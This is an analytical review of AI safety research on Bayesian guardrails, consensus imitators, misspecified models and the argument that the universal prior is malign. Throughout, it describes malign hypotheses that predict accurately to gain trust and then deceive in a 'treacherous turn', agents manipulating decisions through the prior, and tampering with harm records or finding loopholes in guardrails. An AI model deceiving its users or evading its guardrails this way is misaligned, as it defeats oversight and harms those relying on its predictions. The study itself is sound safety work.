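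The proof must therefore show that the truth eventually ranks first. It uses a theorem by Joseph Doob that the posterior weight of the truth tends to 100%, except on a set of hypotheses whose total prior weight is zero. On a countable list, a true hypothesis with positive prior weight can't be in that set, but the proof fails if the true hypothesis has no prior weight.

The result doesn't establish how many observations are needed, and it offers no protection before then. The setting also excludes the hardest cases, hypotheses like Switcher, because a fixed distribution can't change on a certain date. It still allows hypotheses that are wrong only in a rare situation, and these may keep substantial weight until that situation comes up.

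In practice, an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data aren't independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the imitator's top set of hypotheses, with the same parameter alpha. The guardrail uses the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to harm, whereas the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action.

Let w be the prior weight of the truth and δ the acceptable chance of failure. If alpha is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this maximum is no lower than the true probability of harm at every step and for every action. This holds because the truth stays in the top set with at least that probability, and while it is there, the maximum can't be below the truth's estimate.

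The limit holds for all actions at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as long as the guardrail computes the maximum exactly. A neural network could only approximate the maximum, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the approximation.

They also consider tampering with the record of harm. One hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records it. Their predictions match as long as the recording works, so data can't favor either. If alpha is low enough, both will probably be in the top set until the recording first fails. If tampering counts as harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data match the hypothesis about the record, so the hypothesis about real harm loses weight.

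### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm is described by a list of ten random binary digits, and a hidden list of ten digits determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both lists have a 1, and each payout varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows the arms' lists and starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the truth is always among its hypotheses. It prefers arms with higher expected rewards. An episode ends after 25 steps, or sooner if a payout exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. Profit and safety therefore conflict, because the best-paying arms are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

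They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and various limits on the acceptable risk per step. When alpha was close to 1, the top-set guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. When alpha was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged all hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a low alpha.

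Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list often failed to prevent an explosion when the limit was 10% per step. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

The experiment measured explosions and rewards, but not how many safe actions each guardrail blocked. The design is simple enough that this number can be calculated for the first step, before any data come in. The explosion threshold works out to about 4.1. The table below counts an arm as safe if its true probability of exploding is at most 10%, and uses the same limit for the guardrails.

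| Guardrail | Arms allowed | Safe arms blocked | Unsafe arms among those allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all hypotheses | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Maximum over all hypotheses | 5% | 90% | 0% |

The last row applies when alpha is at most 1/1,024, which is also roughly where the theorem begins to guarantee anything. At this setting, the guardrail blocks nine out of ten safe arms. There is a 57% chance that it blocks all ten arms at once and the episode ends before the agent acts.

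A higher alpha causes fewer false alarms but weakens the theorem's guarantee, which disappears at an alpha of 0.1. In a separate test without a guardrail or explosions, Bengio and colleagues found that the limit was valid far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a high alpha usually gave too low an estimate. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

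Adding hypotheses to the top set can only raise the maximum predicted harm. If the truth is already in the set, the only error a malign hypothesis can add is a false alarm, in which a safe action looks dangerous. When hypotheses disagree, the imitator asks the demonstrator, and her answer shifts their weights. A guardrail that blocks an action gets no data on what the action would have done, so a false alarm can persist indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some hypotheses may wrongly predict harm however much data there is. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's scheme, but give no bound on the loss from false alarms.

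### If the true hypothesis is missing

Bengio and colleagues say that their bounds depend on the truth having positive prior weight. They give an example in which it doesn't and the posterior never settles on any hypothesis. For independent data, they offer a partial substitute, in which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, measured by relative entropy (KL divergence). The convergence result then carries over, but the bound may not be safe, because a hypothesis can be the closest overall and still give a rare disaster far too low a probability. They offer no such substitute for dependent data, which is the realistic case.

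One open problem they list is how to derive limits from partial explanations, such as a cautious story about what could go wrong. If this were solved, designers might no longer need a single hypothesis that describes everything correctly.

An unsigned forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check the assumption independently, because confirming it means verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to provide. This overstates the problem for small domains like the slot machine, where designers can list every possibility. The objection is fair for a system that acts in the open world, where designers can argue only that their list is very broad.

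### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, relies on that argument. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety case for it. The system estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, and training pushes its answers toward the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. In the dataset, most texts are recorded as claims by someone, not as facts. Training never rewards an answer for its effect on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

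The paper still explicitly requires realizability. Its hypotheses are causal models of the world, all with positive prior weight, and at least one must be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so they should be able to express every known scientific model. This supports the claim that the set of hypotheses is broad, but it doesn't show that any of them is exactly right or that a correct one would have much weight.

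Their main safety theorem doesn't use the requirement. It addresses the risk that imperfect training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose errors combine to let harm through the guardrail. Suppose that before training, at most one in a billion predictors at any given level of accuracy is dangerous, and that training raises this share by at most a factor of 1,000. The theorem multiplies these two numbers, so the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

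The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is informal. In one example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a single blind spot about one kind of manipulation could cause all of them.

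The theorem does not need a true hypothesis because it measures danger by the posterior's predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight and predicts that a certain answer will definitely cause harm, while all the others predict no risk. Harm is certain, but the theorem uses the posterior risk, which is 1%. The earlier guardrail would use the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis in its top set, which would be 100% if that set included the true hypothesis.

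An additional assumption, "guardrail adequacy", requires that even a perfect copy of the posterior, used with the guardrail, adds only an acceptable amount of risk, with risk again measured under the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle the separate question of whether the posterior reflects the real dangers. If malign hypotheses dominated the posterior, a predictor that matched it exactly would still count as honest. In response, Bengio and colleagues posit, but do not prove, that under a broad prior, the mechanisms needed to bring about a difficult harmful outcome should make up only a small part of the possible models.

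## The objection that no hypothesis about a complex world is right in everything

Defenders of these schemes argue that a very broad list of hypotheses should include the true one. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski objects that a consensus algorithm needs much more than that, because a correct and benign hypothesis must also stay in the top set for as long as the system runs. Demski considers this unrealistic because the world is so big and complex that "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers".

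Demski words one part of his objection too strongly. He writes that malign hypotheses must never "out-guess" the benign one, and that it is unrealistic to expect them never to get lucky. But Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues allows for luck, as long as the data come from the hypothesis that it protects. Demski's objection therefore depends on whether the true hypothesis is missing from the list and, if so, whether a benign but imperfect one can stay near the top.

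### Why the true hypothesis may be missing

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a general reason in *Embedded Agency* to expect that the true hypothesis is missing from an agent's hypothesis space. Most theories of rational action treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and could in principle keep a complete copy of it in mind. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it is smaller than that world and has no room for an exact model of it. A complete model would also have to describe the agent in full detail, including the model itself.

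Even the universal prior, which covers every environment that a program can reproduce, doesn't avoid this problem. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, uses this prior, but AIXI weighs every possible program and so is not itself computable. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

Practical learners are computable, but they face a smaller version of the same difficulty. Suppose a learner runs 1,000 models at every step, and its output affects what happens next. To predict those effects exactly, one of the models would have to redo the work of all 1,000, including its own, unless there is a shortcut.

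Predictions can also change the events they are about. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road that is still being built. If the builders see the map and deliberately build a different route, no map can be accurate. Game theorists face this problem whenever players try to predict one another. Their "grain of truth" requirement is that each player give some probability to the others' true behavior. The most general solution that Demski and Garrabrant describe requires agents with unlimited computing power.

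They also point out that a small agent could, in one sense, have the right hypothesis. It might know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, but be unable to work out what follows from them. Such an agent still couldn't update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, because it couldn't calculate that probability.

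These arguments are strongest for models of the whole world, such as those in the pessimistic agent and the guardrails. Cohen holds that an imitator avoids the problem because it can be bigger than the person it models. In any case, the true hypothesis can be missing without disaster. A hypothesis can be wrong about many things and still be benign, and one benign hypothesis in the top set is enough to block a catastrophic action to which it assigns a very low probability. Safety then depends on whether such a hypothesis stays in the top set.

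### Sally, Ted and Jerry

When Cohen asked what out-guessing meant, Demski gave an example. An imitator is learning to copy a woman called Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things. None of these opinions can be predicted from the others, so no hypothesis gets all of them right from the start. After a while, the top 100 hypotheses all predict Sally well in ordinary situations, and each has made a lucky guess about one of her peculiarities.

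Suppose a benign hypothesis happens to be right about Sally's choices involving flowers, and a malign one happens to be right about her choices involving butter. Butter then unexpectedly becomes a major part of her life. The benign hypothesis may soon predict her choices about butter correctly, but by then it has lost a lot of posterior weight to the malign one and may have dropped out of the top 100. It would have kept its place if flowers had come up instead. Once all the benign hypotheses have dropped out in this way, the malign ones can coordinate a treacherous turn.

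Suppose, for example, that Jerry assigns 90% probability to each choice Sally makes about butter, and Ted assigns 50%. Each choice then multiplies Jerry's weight relative to Ted's by 1.8. If Ted needs ten choices to catch up, Jerry gains a factor of about 360. If they started with equal weight, that is enough to remove Ted from the top set when alpha is 0.01, but not when alpha is 10⁻¹⁴, the value in the travel agency experiment.

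A low alpha therefore protects Ted against one surprise. But learning about butter doesn't restore the weight Ted lost, because afterward the two hypotheses predict equally well. Ted can recover only if a subject comes up that Jerry has to learn. Suppose each new subject shifts their relative weight by a factor of 360 and is equally likely to favor either one. At an alpha of 10⁻¹⁴, a hypothesis drops out when the other is six subjects ahead. This takes 36 subjects on average, and Ted is the one that drops out half the time.

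### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The same thing can happen when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses about her. "Low" gives heads a probability of 40% and "High" gives it 60%, so both are wrong by 10 percentage points.

Each head multiplies the odds of High against Low by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. With alpha at 10⁻¹⁴, Low drops out once heads outnumber tails by 80, because 1.5⁸⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁴. The table gives the chance that this has happened at least once, for a learner that sees every toss.

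| Number of tosses | Chance that Low has dropped out |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 6,400 | 32% |
| 25,600 | 62% |
| 640,000 | 92% |

The chance approaches 100% as the run gets longer. The same figures apply to High. If Low were true, Theorem 2 would limit the chance that it ever drops out to two in 100 trillion.

The proof of Theorem 2 fails here for the same reason as in the help desk example when neither model was true. After one toss of a fair coin, the expected inverse of Low's weight rises from 2 to 2.08, and the proof requires that it not rise at all.

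For the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, the loss is also permanent. While both hypotheses are in the top set, the lower of the probabilities they give each of the two actions is 40%, so the imitator asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. Once one hypothesis drops out, the imitator never asks again, so it never gets the data that could reverse the ranking. On average, the first hypothesis drops out after 6,400 answers from the demonstrator, or 32,000 steps. If Low is benign and High is malign, there is a 50% chance that only the malign hypothesis remains.

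A lower alpha delays the loss of the benign hypothesis but doesn't prevent it. Reducing alpha from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ doubles the required lead to 160 and quadruples the average wait. During that time, the demonstrator still has to make a fifth of the decisions. The designers therefore have to choose between an imitator that keeps asking the demonstrator and one that may lose its benign hypothesis.

They wouldn't face this choice if the list included the true hypothesis. Suppose a third hypothesis, "Fair", gives heads 50%, and all three start with equal weight. The chance that Fair ever drops out is at most three in 100 trillion. Each wrong hypothesis loses about 2% of its weight relative to Fair per observed toss, on average, so it drops out after about 1,600 tosses. Once both are gone, the questions stop, and the imitator is left with the true hypothesis.

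Two wrong hypotheses are rarely tied exactly, but a small difference in accuracy between them can be worse than a tie. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, High is slightly closer to the truth than Low. Heads then outnumber tails by an average of 4 per 100 tosses, and Low drops out after an average of about 2,000 tosses. High has only a 0.2% chance of dropping out first. If Low is the benign hypothesis, the learner almost certainly loses it because of a difference in accuracy unrelated to safety.

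### What statisticians know about wrong models

Statisticians call this situation misspecification, and many regard it as the normal case. Jewson (2026) writes in a review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly in practice. In ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't remove the effect of a wrong model.

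The classic result is from Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). If the model is correct, the posterior converges to the true value. If it is incorrect, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of weight among them. This is the formal basis of Demski's remark that the ranking of hypotheses can oscillate forever.

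The surviving hypotheses are those closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much larger classes of models, assuming independent observations. Because KL divergence measures average accuracy, the closest hypothesis may be a malign one that predicts well until a wrong prediction would do harm.

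The measure is also very sensitive to rare events. Jewson explains that the penalty for an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Removing a single outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can therefore lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose the demonstrator does something odd but harmless, to which a benign hypothesis gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and an equally weighted rival gave 50%. At an alpha of 10⁻¹⁴, the benign hypothesis drops out after that one action.

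Given enough data, a learner is likely to strongly favour one of two equally wrong hypotheses over the other, as Autzen (2017) shows in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*. A fair coin is tossed many times, and the learner considers only models that are clearly biased towards heads or clearly biased towards tails. As the number of tosses grows, the posterior probability of the heads-biased group is almost certain to be close to 0 or 1, with equal chances of each. With Low and High, there is a 91% chance that one of them has more than 99% of the weight after 10,000 tosses.

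The learner can still switch to the other hypothesis later. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a similar case in *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), in which each observation comes from one of two bell curves, centered on −1 and +1, with equal probability. The learner assumes that all the observations come from one of the curves, but doesn't know which. Its posterior wanders between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other, and it spends less and less time undecided. Before the learner sees any data, its forecast is exactly right because it averages the two curves equally, and learning makes the forecast worse. The same is true of Low and High, whose average forecast starts at 50%.

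Shalizi adds that no sensible statistician would be fooled, because a routine comparison of the model with the data would reveal the mismatch. He notes that this check is not part of formal Bayesian inference. An imitator that learns only from its own questions would need another source of data for the check, because it asks no questions when its top set has only one member.

The effect also occurs in real research. Bayesian methods for reconstructing the family trees of species from genetic sequences have long produced suspiciously high probabilities for particular trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, attribute this to comparing models that are nearly equally wrong. The method can then strongly support one model and reject the others, even without an exact tie.

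Autzen writes that when one model is clearly closer to the truth than its rivals, Bayesian inference behaves much better, and the posterior probability of the closest model converges to 1. This is reassuring for a scientist who wants the best available approximation, but less so for someone relying on a consensus algorithm, because the closest model may be malign. Which hypothesis is closest can also depend on which subjects have come up so far, as in the Sally example.

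Even convergence to the best approximation can fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied linear regression, one of the simplest tools in statistics. Their model assumed constant random noise, but the noise in their data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior weight shifted to ever more complicated models instead of converging. As a remedy, they propose reducing the influence of the data in Bayes' rule. Their experiments concern ordinary wrong models and don't show how often such failures happen, but the error that caused them is common.

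Adding closer approximations to the list doesn't always help either. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, give an example where the observations are whole numbers. The prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth, so the list includes hypotheses that match the true probabilities of any finite set of outcomes as closely as one likes. The posterior still converges to a different distribution. This can happen only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For a coin or a die, any prior that doesn't exclude the truth or its close neighbors leads to the right answer. Cohen and colleagues left open whether a close approximation to the demonstrator is enough, and the example is relevant because it shows that a hypothesis can match her common actions very closely and still be outranked because of the rare ones.

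Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. One guarantee holds in full even if none of the hypotheses is true. On any sequence of data, the Bayes mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the data. With Low and High, the mixture's penalty is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of the better hypothesis, even after a million tosses.

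But the guarantee covers only accuracy relative to the hypotheses on the list. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the learner's probabilities may not match real frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify causes. The known results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability. A consensus algorithm needs a particular benign hypothesis to keep its weight, but that hypothesis can lose that weight even while the mixture predicts almost as well as its best member.

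### Whether there is a best benign hypothesis

Cohen first replied that even if no realistic hypothesis is right about everything, there will be a best realistic benign one, and the argument can be about that hypothesis instead of the true one. Demski answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since different hypotheses may have the lowest loss at different times.

Cohen then explained that he had a finite run in mind. One hypothesis will be the best at the end. A hypothesis can't easily recover from a tiny weight, so the best one's weight was probably never that small, and designers can set alpha low enough to keep it in the top set throughout.

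We can check this with the coin. With alpha at 10⁻¹⁴ and a learner that sees every toss, whichever of Low and High is ahead at the end had dropped out earlier in 5% of runs of 6,400 tosses, 32% of runs of 25,600 and 84% of runs of 640,000. Cohen's reasoning is therefore good for short runs, but it gets worse as runs get longer unless alpha is lowered too. To keep the chance of losing Low below one in 10,000 over a million tosses, alpha would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁸⁵.

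The reply also works only if the hypothesis that is best at the end is benign. If Low is the only benign hypothesis, it is the best benign one, but it still finishes behind High about half the time.

Cohen accepted that the ranking can oscillate forever if a system runs without limit on a fixed, finite list of hypotheses that excludes the true one. He doubted that this would happen to intelligent systems in practice, because they can come up with new hypotheses. For example, a system with one hypothesis that explains Sally's relationship to butter and another that explains her relationship to flowers could easily combine the two.

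This would help with any fixed set of subjects. If Sally has 20 independent peculiarities and each can take two forms, there are about a million combinations, and a list of all of them includes the right one. But with 100 peculiarities, the right combination starts with a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by Theorem 2 alpha would have to be below 10⁻³² to keep the risk of losing it under 1%. If new peculiarities keep appearing, no finite list is complete. A combination added later also needs a starting weight, and Cohen didn't specify how to choose one.

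Cohen's strongest reply concerns the pairing of Ted with flowers and Jerry with butter. If realistic hypotheses can be right about only some things about Sally, that limit should apply equally to benign and malign ones. There should then also be a malign hypothesis that is right about flowers and a benign one that is right about butter. When butter comes up, both hypotheses that are right about it gain weight. He concluded that only the relative weight of benign and malign hypotheses matters, as it does when the true hypothesis is on the list.

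The argument works well for the coin. Suppose Low and High each come in a benign and a malign version, and the malign version has 1,000 times the weight of its benign twin. The twins make identical predictions until the malign one turns treacherous, so until then no sequence of tosses can change the ratio of their weights. Whichever pair is ahead has at least half the total weight, so its benign version always has at least about one part in 2,000. An alpha of 0.0001 therefore keeps a benign hypothesis in the top set for as long as the system runs, even though none of the four hypotheses is true.

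This guarantee doesn't need realizability, but it does need every malign hypothesis that might rank first to have a benign twin that predicts equally well up to the treacherous turn. The twin's weight also can't be too much smaller. Cohen acknowledged that a system that searches for hypotheses efficiently, instead of going through all reasonable ones, might find the malign version of a good hypothesis and miss the benign one. He did not claim to have a search method that reliably includes benign hypotheses.

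Demski wrote that this way of thinking about the problem was new to him and that he wasn't sure what to make of it. He had assumed that without realizability there was no particular reason for the benign hypothesis to stay above any given rank, and he asked Cohen to explain the argument in more detail. If every malign hypothesis does have a benign twin, the scheme's safety depends on how much more prior weight the malign version can have than its twin.

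## The argument that malign hypotheses outrank the true one in the universal prior

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if someone used the universal prior to make an important decision, most of the weight would probably belong to programs containing agents who want to manipulate that decision. This is surprising because one would naturally expect a malign hypothesis to have less weight than its benign twin. It needs all the code that makes the benign one accurate, plus extra code for the treacherous turn, and longer programs have less weight in the universal prior.

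Nobody has proved or refuted this claim. The debate has mostly taken place in informal posts. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten from 2018 to 2025. The participants' figures are guesses because nobody can calculate how long the relevant programs would be.

### Why the shortest program may take a detour

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains the starting point with an invented programming language called "python^10". A programmer using it has to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quoted text. It also has Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python code. A program with 1,000 letters takes 10,000 keystrokes to write directly, but only about 1,040 if the programmer types exec the long way and puts the program in quotation marks. For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is therefore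 an ordinary Python program inside a wrapper. If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, its shortest programs would bypass them.

Xu then considers how a program might predict what a particular person will type. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe simulation may have the shortest code, because the starting conditions of the universe are probably easier to describe than the state of the Earth on a given day. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so the size of the simulation does not count against it.

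A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simpler laws, this might be the shortest way to describe ours, just as going through ordinary Python can be the shortest way to write a program in python^10. But the inhabitants would then control part of the prediction, and they might want something from whoever relies on it.

### Agents inside short programs

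In Christiano's example, an AI has a camera and uses the universal prior to predict what the camera will record. The obvious candidate for the true hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and prints the camera's data. The laws of physics may take little code, but the program also needs a rule for finding one camera on one planet, following it through space and turning its electrical signals into symbols. This rule is long because nothing in the laws of physics distinguishes this camera.

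Any program that simulates a universe needs such a rule. The part of the universe that the rule reads is called the output channel, and some channels are much easier to describe than a camera. For example, a program simulating Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple update rule, could read one particular cell at regular intervals.

Christiano next argues that very short programs can produce universes with intelligent life. He expects that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, needs only two to four internal states to do this. Xu estimates the program length for the Game of Life. He allows a few bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 for reading a cell, which totals about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

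The starting pattern is the weak point in this estimate. Xu notes that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that one of 12 cells copies itself in a related game, but he gives no example of a pattern that leads to intelligent life. The length of the rules also varies from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the low end because the agents can concentrate on users whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe a short description.

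Some of the agents may then discover that their laws of physics are simple and conclude that what happens in their world affects the universal prior. If people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions, the agents could influence those decisions. Xu's example of a decision worth manipulating is which program to write and run next. The agents might get the users to run a program that shares the agents' values, or even one that recreates the agents.

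Only a small share of civilizations needs to act on this idea. If one in 1,000 does, the programs in which this happens have a thousandth of the weight they would have if every civilization did, which is equivalent to making each program about 10 bits longer. A civilization could also act only if a random event with a 1% chance occurs, which adds log₂(100), or about 7 bits.

Cohen objected that acting at random in this way reduces what the agents gain as much as what they give up. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If the agents act only half the time, the ratio falls to 500, and they still control 99.8% while giving up half as much. This strategy works only if their programs start with far more weight than the true one, and most of the argument is about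 whether they do.

### Counting the bits

Christiano illustrated the advantage with two invented figures. He supposed that, of all the rules for reading data out of a universe with fixed laws, a fraction of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ read a particular camera on Earth, and perhaps 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the most energetic events, which an advanced civilization could control. The civilization's channel would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera, a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

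The agents also have to send the right data. They can't know which camera the user has, so they look for places where someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, pick one at random and reproduce its data. If there are a trillion such places, each gets a trillionth of the agents' weight, a reduction of 40 bits. The table combines Christiano's two figures with the assumed trillion places and an assumed 1% chance that the agents act.

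| | Program that reads the camera | Programs in which agents send the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the channel | 1,000 bits | 600 bits |
| Deciding to act | 0 | 7 |
| Choosing this camera's data | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 647 |

The agents still have a 353-bit advantage. It is this large because they choose among important decisions, while the rule in the other program has to single out the camera from everything in the universe. The agents' search may take an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't lengthen the program because they do it while the program runs.

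This saving is called the "anthropic update". Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the agents' own universe, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents shorten their list by a factor of a billion to a trillion. Without this saving, the 40 bits in the table would be 70 to 80.

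One part of Christiano's argument rests on a standard mathematical result. Let q be the probability distribution of the data that feed into important decisions. Averaged over those decisions, no forecast has a better logarithmic score than q. If the agents reproduce q, their weight relative to any rival should therefore hold steady or grow, on average, as data come in. The result doesn't establish that agents inside a program could work out q or send it through a channel that anyone reads.

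Nobody has calculated either channel figure, and Christiano called the first one arbitrary. If the agents' best channel had a fraction of 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, the program that reads the camera would be ahead by 147 bits. The table also assumes that both programs use the same laws of physics. If the agents live in a universe with different laws, the comparison must also include the difference in length between the two sets of laws.

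### How often the agents can deceive

The agents predict well for long enough to gain the user's trust, then make a false prediction at a moment of their choosing. Xu discusses the objection that a program that switches from honest to malign must be longer than one that stays honest. This is true of a program like Switcher, which has the date of the switch in its code. But nobody has to program the switch into a universe that contains agents, because the agents decide on it themselves.

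They can deceive the predictor only a limited number of times, though. Suppose their programs start with 2³⁵³ times the weight of the true one, and the true one gives probability 1 to everything that happens. For the Bayes mixture to give a false outcome a probability above one half, programs with most of the weight have to predict it. Bayes' rule then removes more than half of the total weight. This can happen at most 353 times before only the true program is left. Like Solomonoff's error bound, this limit doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and the first one could cause a catastrophe.

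Christiano expects some civilizations to "play it straight" and keep predicting accurately, but he expects most to eventually pursue their own agendas. An honest civilization in the same kind of universe would be a benign twin in the sense of Cohen's reply to Demski. It could block the deception if its weight were high enough to place it in the top set.

### Whether the agents can find their output channel

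Cohen's main objection is that the agents cannot know how anyone reads their world. He pictures the program as a Turing machine that computes on work tapes, where the agents live, and prints its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing written there can affect the agents or give them evidence about that tape.

Cohen gives the example of a machine with ten internal states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. It can be in 80 situations, and in each one it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing to the output tape. This allows 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, output rules, all equally probable. Even if the agents knew everything else about the machine, they could only guess which rule it used. A state might be central to how their entire world works and still have no special connection to the output. In his view, intelligence and effort do not help with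 this kind of uncertainty.

Christiano replied that the same uncertainty affects the program that reads the camera. For instance, the agents don't know whether the machine will read a certain signal as 0 or 1. If they guess wrong, every symbol is reversed and the first data rule that version out; otherwise the whole message is correct. This choice adds one bit to their hypothesis, and a rule that reads the camera has to make the same choice.

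He also pointed out that none of Cohen's 10³⁸ simple rules would read a camera, because that takes many more internal states. The agents can ignore channels beyond their control and send the same message through many others at once, for example in high-energy particles, in star-sized clumps of matter and through a quadrillion cameras, so they don't have to identify the one rule that someone is using. They succeed if the rules that pick up one of these signals have more combined weight than the rules that read the original camera.

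Christiano's reply refutes the claim that the agents gain nothing from effort, because more reading rules would pick up a message in a quadrillion places than a message in one place. Cohen later accepted that it wasn't quite right to call the agents completely ignorant, since they can expect the output to have a simple description in terms of their world. He still thought that this gave them very little control.

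The agents may also be unable to control simple channels. The easiest cell to describe in the Game of Life might be one that was alive at the start, and a program would probably begin reading it long before any agents evolved. Xu answers, following Christiano, that a program for the camera must also begin reading late, and that large numbers can have short descriptions. If physical limits prevent the agents from controlling a very fast channel, they can use a slower one. Christiano conceded that agents who appear late in the history of a large universe are at some disadvantage, but considered it small.

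Cohen also argued that a treacherous turn would be suicidal. If the agents believe that someone is running their program, they must assume that its output has matched the real data so far. One false prediction could end the run and their world with it, so they should keep predicting correctly. Christiano considers a different case, in which nobody runs these programs and the user only reasons about what the universal prior contains. The agents also target channels that haven't produced any output yet, such as the camera's channel before someone builds the camera.

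### A shorter program without the agents

Cohen then proposed a competing program with no agents inside it who could later betray the user. If focusing on important decisions saves so many bits, a program could do this directly, by searching the prior for data that matter to decision-makers and printing them. He estimated the length of each step in bits and gave a range that he was 50% confident would contain his estimate after another hour's thought.

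| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their world has not produced any output yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about the output channel | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send data that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| A program that selects such data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

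By these estimates, the honest program is 66 bits shorter and has about 10²⁰ times as much weight. During the exchange, Cohen lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 to 25 bits, which still leaves the honest program 51 bits shorter.

The five bits for deception imply that only one in 32 civilizations that send such data would deceive anyone. Cohen thought that most would send accurate data to keep their own world running. Together, the two decisions in the table account for 20 bits, so about one civilization in a million would attempt the whole plan. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

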